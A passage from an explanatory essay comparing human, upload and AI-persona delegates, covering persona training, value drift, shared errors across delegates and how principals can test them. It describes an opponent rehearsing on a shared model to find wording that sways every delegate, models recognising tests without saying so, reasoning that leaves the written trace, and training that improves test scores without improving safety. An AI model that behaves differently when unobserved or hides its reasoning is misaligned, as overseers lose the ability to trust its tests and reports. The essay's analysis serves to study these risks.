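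If the model's input completely determines someone's next action, one run of the simulation gives the right answer, and predicting takes no more computation than simulating. Wyeth's proposed remedy is therefore to train the model on detailed recordings of the person's brain activity. The model might then learn only to read off a decision the brain had already made, so Wyeth would use increasingly out-of-date recordings as training goes on. Wyeth would also train the model from scratch, because one built on a huge existing model might already be smarter than the person.

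Nobody has shown that this works. Wyeth considers the person's surroundings the biggest obstacle. If Ana's phone rings during a recording, the model has to predict the caller as well as Ana, which makes the problem hard again, so training would need a very carefully controlled environment. Ordinary personas do nearly the opposite of what Wyeth recommends. They start from a very large model trained on text by millions of people, and they use no brain data.

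### Does further training wear the person away?

Anthropic's persona selection account suggests that an assistant's character comes from the human characters the model learned in pretraining. A sceptic writing in 2026 accepted this account for the sake of argument but still expected it to fail for AI far beyond human ability. The training text contains no real example of such a mind, so the model would have to extrapolate how its character would grow. People's values change through experience and reflection, whereas a model's would change through vast numbers of rewarded programming and maths problems. The sceptic saw no reason to expect both processes to produce the same values.

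The sceptic also suggested a mechanism. Suppose a model makes many attempts at a hard problem, some at the level of a bright person and a few well beyond any human. The parts of the network that learned to predict people are most active in the human-level attempts. If training rewards the best attempts, it strengthens other parts of the network over the parts that predict people.

Other people in the discussion gave several replies:

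- Rewarding good mathematics mostly improves mathematical skill, and the model still learns to use that skill for whatever goal the user sets. One participant worried less about losing the human parts than about rewarding relentlessness, which fiction associates with dangerous AIs.
- Developers can alternate the two kinds of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this after training on reasoning problems had damaged its model's ordinary prose.
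- People who enhanced their own intelligence would have no kind superintelligence to copy either, so the objection may count against them as well.
- Developers could stop at personas of human-level safety researchers, whose characters are well represented in the text, and give them the harder problem.

In a related discussion, another sceptic argued that alternating the training would eventually stop working, because training a model to be honest relies on what it learned from human text, where people who promise to be honest usually are. If the people in that text who made this promise had all lied, the same training would teach the model to lie. As a model learns more from its own discoveries, there is less reason to expect the associations from human text to hold. The reply was that a model's existing values could guide what it learns, much as social instincts guide people.

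None of this was measured on a superhuman model. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, considers choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after idealised reflection and what a median human would. He thinks it would be close, and he would probably choose Claude, but he remains very worried about future models. His judgement also concerns Claude's own character, and a delegate that replaced Ana's values with Claude's would be a bad delegate even if Claude's were better.

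This dispute matters little for a delegate that sorts comments, because it doesn't need superhuman ability. It matters much more for plans in which a persona thinks for centuries or keeps learning.

### One model behind a million delegates

If a million people use personas on one language model to vote for them, many of the personas may make the same mistakes, whereas relatives voting for them would make fairly separate mistakes.

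Suppose 49% of a million voters support a proposal. Human delegates who each have a 5% chance of casting the wrong vote, in either direction, would report about 49.1% support, and the proposal would fail. Personas that vote correctly for every supporter but wrongly for 3% of opponents would report 50.5%, and it would pass. The personas would cast less than a third as many wrong votes, but they would change the result because all their errors favor the proposal.

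A developer can also change these leanings for everyone at once. In Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), researchers analysed 300,000 conversations and compared Claude models whose character training differed slightly. They placed the values Claude expressed on four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. They studied the assistant's own replies, not its imitations of people, so the models could differ less when they imitate people. But if any of the differences carry over, a software update could shift the leanings of a million delegates overnight, even though no principal had changed their mind.

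Opponents can also exploit weaknesses that delegates share. If Ana's delegate runs on a public model, her landlord can build a rough persona of a tenant on the same model, practise in private until some wording wins a higher rent, and then use that wording on every tenant whose delegate runs on that model. The landlord couldn't rehearse a negotiation with Ana's sister a thousand times without her noticing.

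Whoever writes the prompts has similar power. A company that runs a million delegates could add one line telling them to favour compromise when a principal's record is unclear. To get the same effect from a million relatives, it would have to persuade them one at a time, and some would refuse or complain publicly. One participant in a forum discussion about using imitated humans in large numbers noted that the operator could control all the imitations' information, watch everything they did, and reward or punish them almost for free. The participant called this "a dictator's dream" and meant it as a reason to think people could keep the imitations under control. That control is less reassuring for principals, who usually aren't the operators.

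### What a principal can check

The same control makes a persona much easier to test than a person. Ana can ask it whether to take a job abroad, erase the conversation, and ask again with the arguments in a different order. If the answer changes, she knows the order mattered. She couldn't test her sister this way, because her sister would remember the first conversation. Ana could restart an upload too, but she might be wronging a conscious copy of herself each time. She can also compare the persona's answers to short questions with her own, as the studies of fidelity did.

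Researchers can also partly inspect a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. Some descriptions revealed what the model had inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. A tool like this might show that a delegate has filled a gap in Ana's record by treating her as a homeowner.

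In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested without writing this down. A delegate that recognises a test may behave differently when the decision is real. The descriptions aren't enough evidence on their own, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and not truthful explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

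Reading a delegate's written reasoning may become less useful, because it could leave out more of what produced the delegate's answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The greatest difficulty is that a test result may not hold in a new setting. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that training on cases similar to a test reduced bad behaviour on that test but not in separate audits, so such training can improve test results without making a model much safer. Training on explanations of why some actions are better, or on stories about AIs behaving admirably, generalized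 more widely.

These findings are about how an assistant behaves, not how accurately it imitates someone, but a developer who tunes a persona until it passes its tests could have the same problem. If Ana's delegate matches her on fifty questions about rent, she has some reason to trust it on the fifty-first, but much less reason to trust it on how to divide an inheritance, and very little on what she would value after a century of thought.

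| | Another person, such as Ana's sister | Upload of Ana | Persona of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity error | Often large, even among close relatives | None, if the copy is perfect | Measurable on short questions, mostly unknown after long thought |
| Drift | Her own views change at a human pace | Ana's views may change greatly, and much faster than the original's | The model may miss Ana's real changes and add persona drift |
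| Shared error | Mostly separate from other delegates' errors | Separate for each principal, but the same in every copy of Ana | Potentially common to every delegate on the same model |
| Ease of checking | Ana can question her but can't erase her memory | Ana could rerun it, perhaps at a moral cost | Ana can rerun, reset and compare it cheaply, and researchers can partly inspect it |
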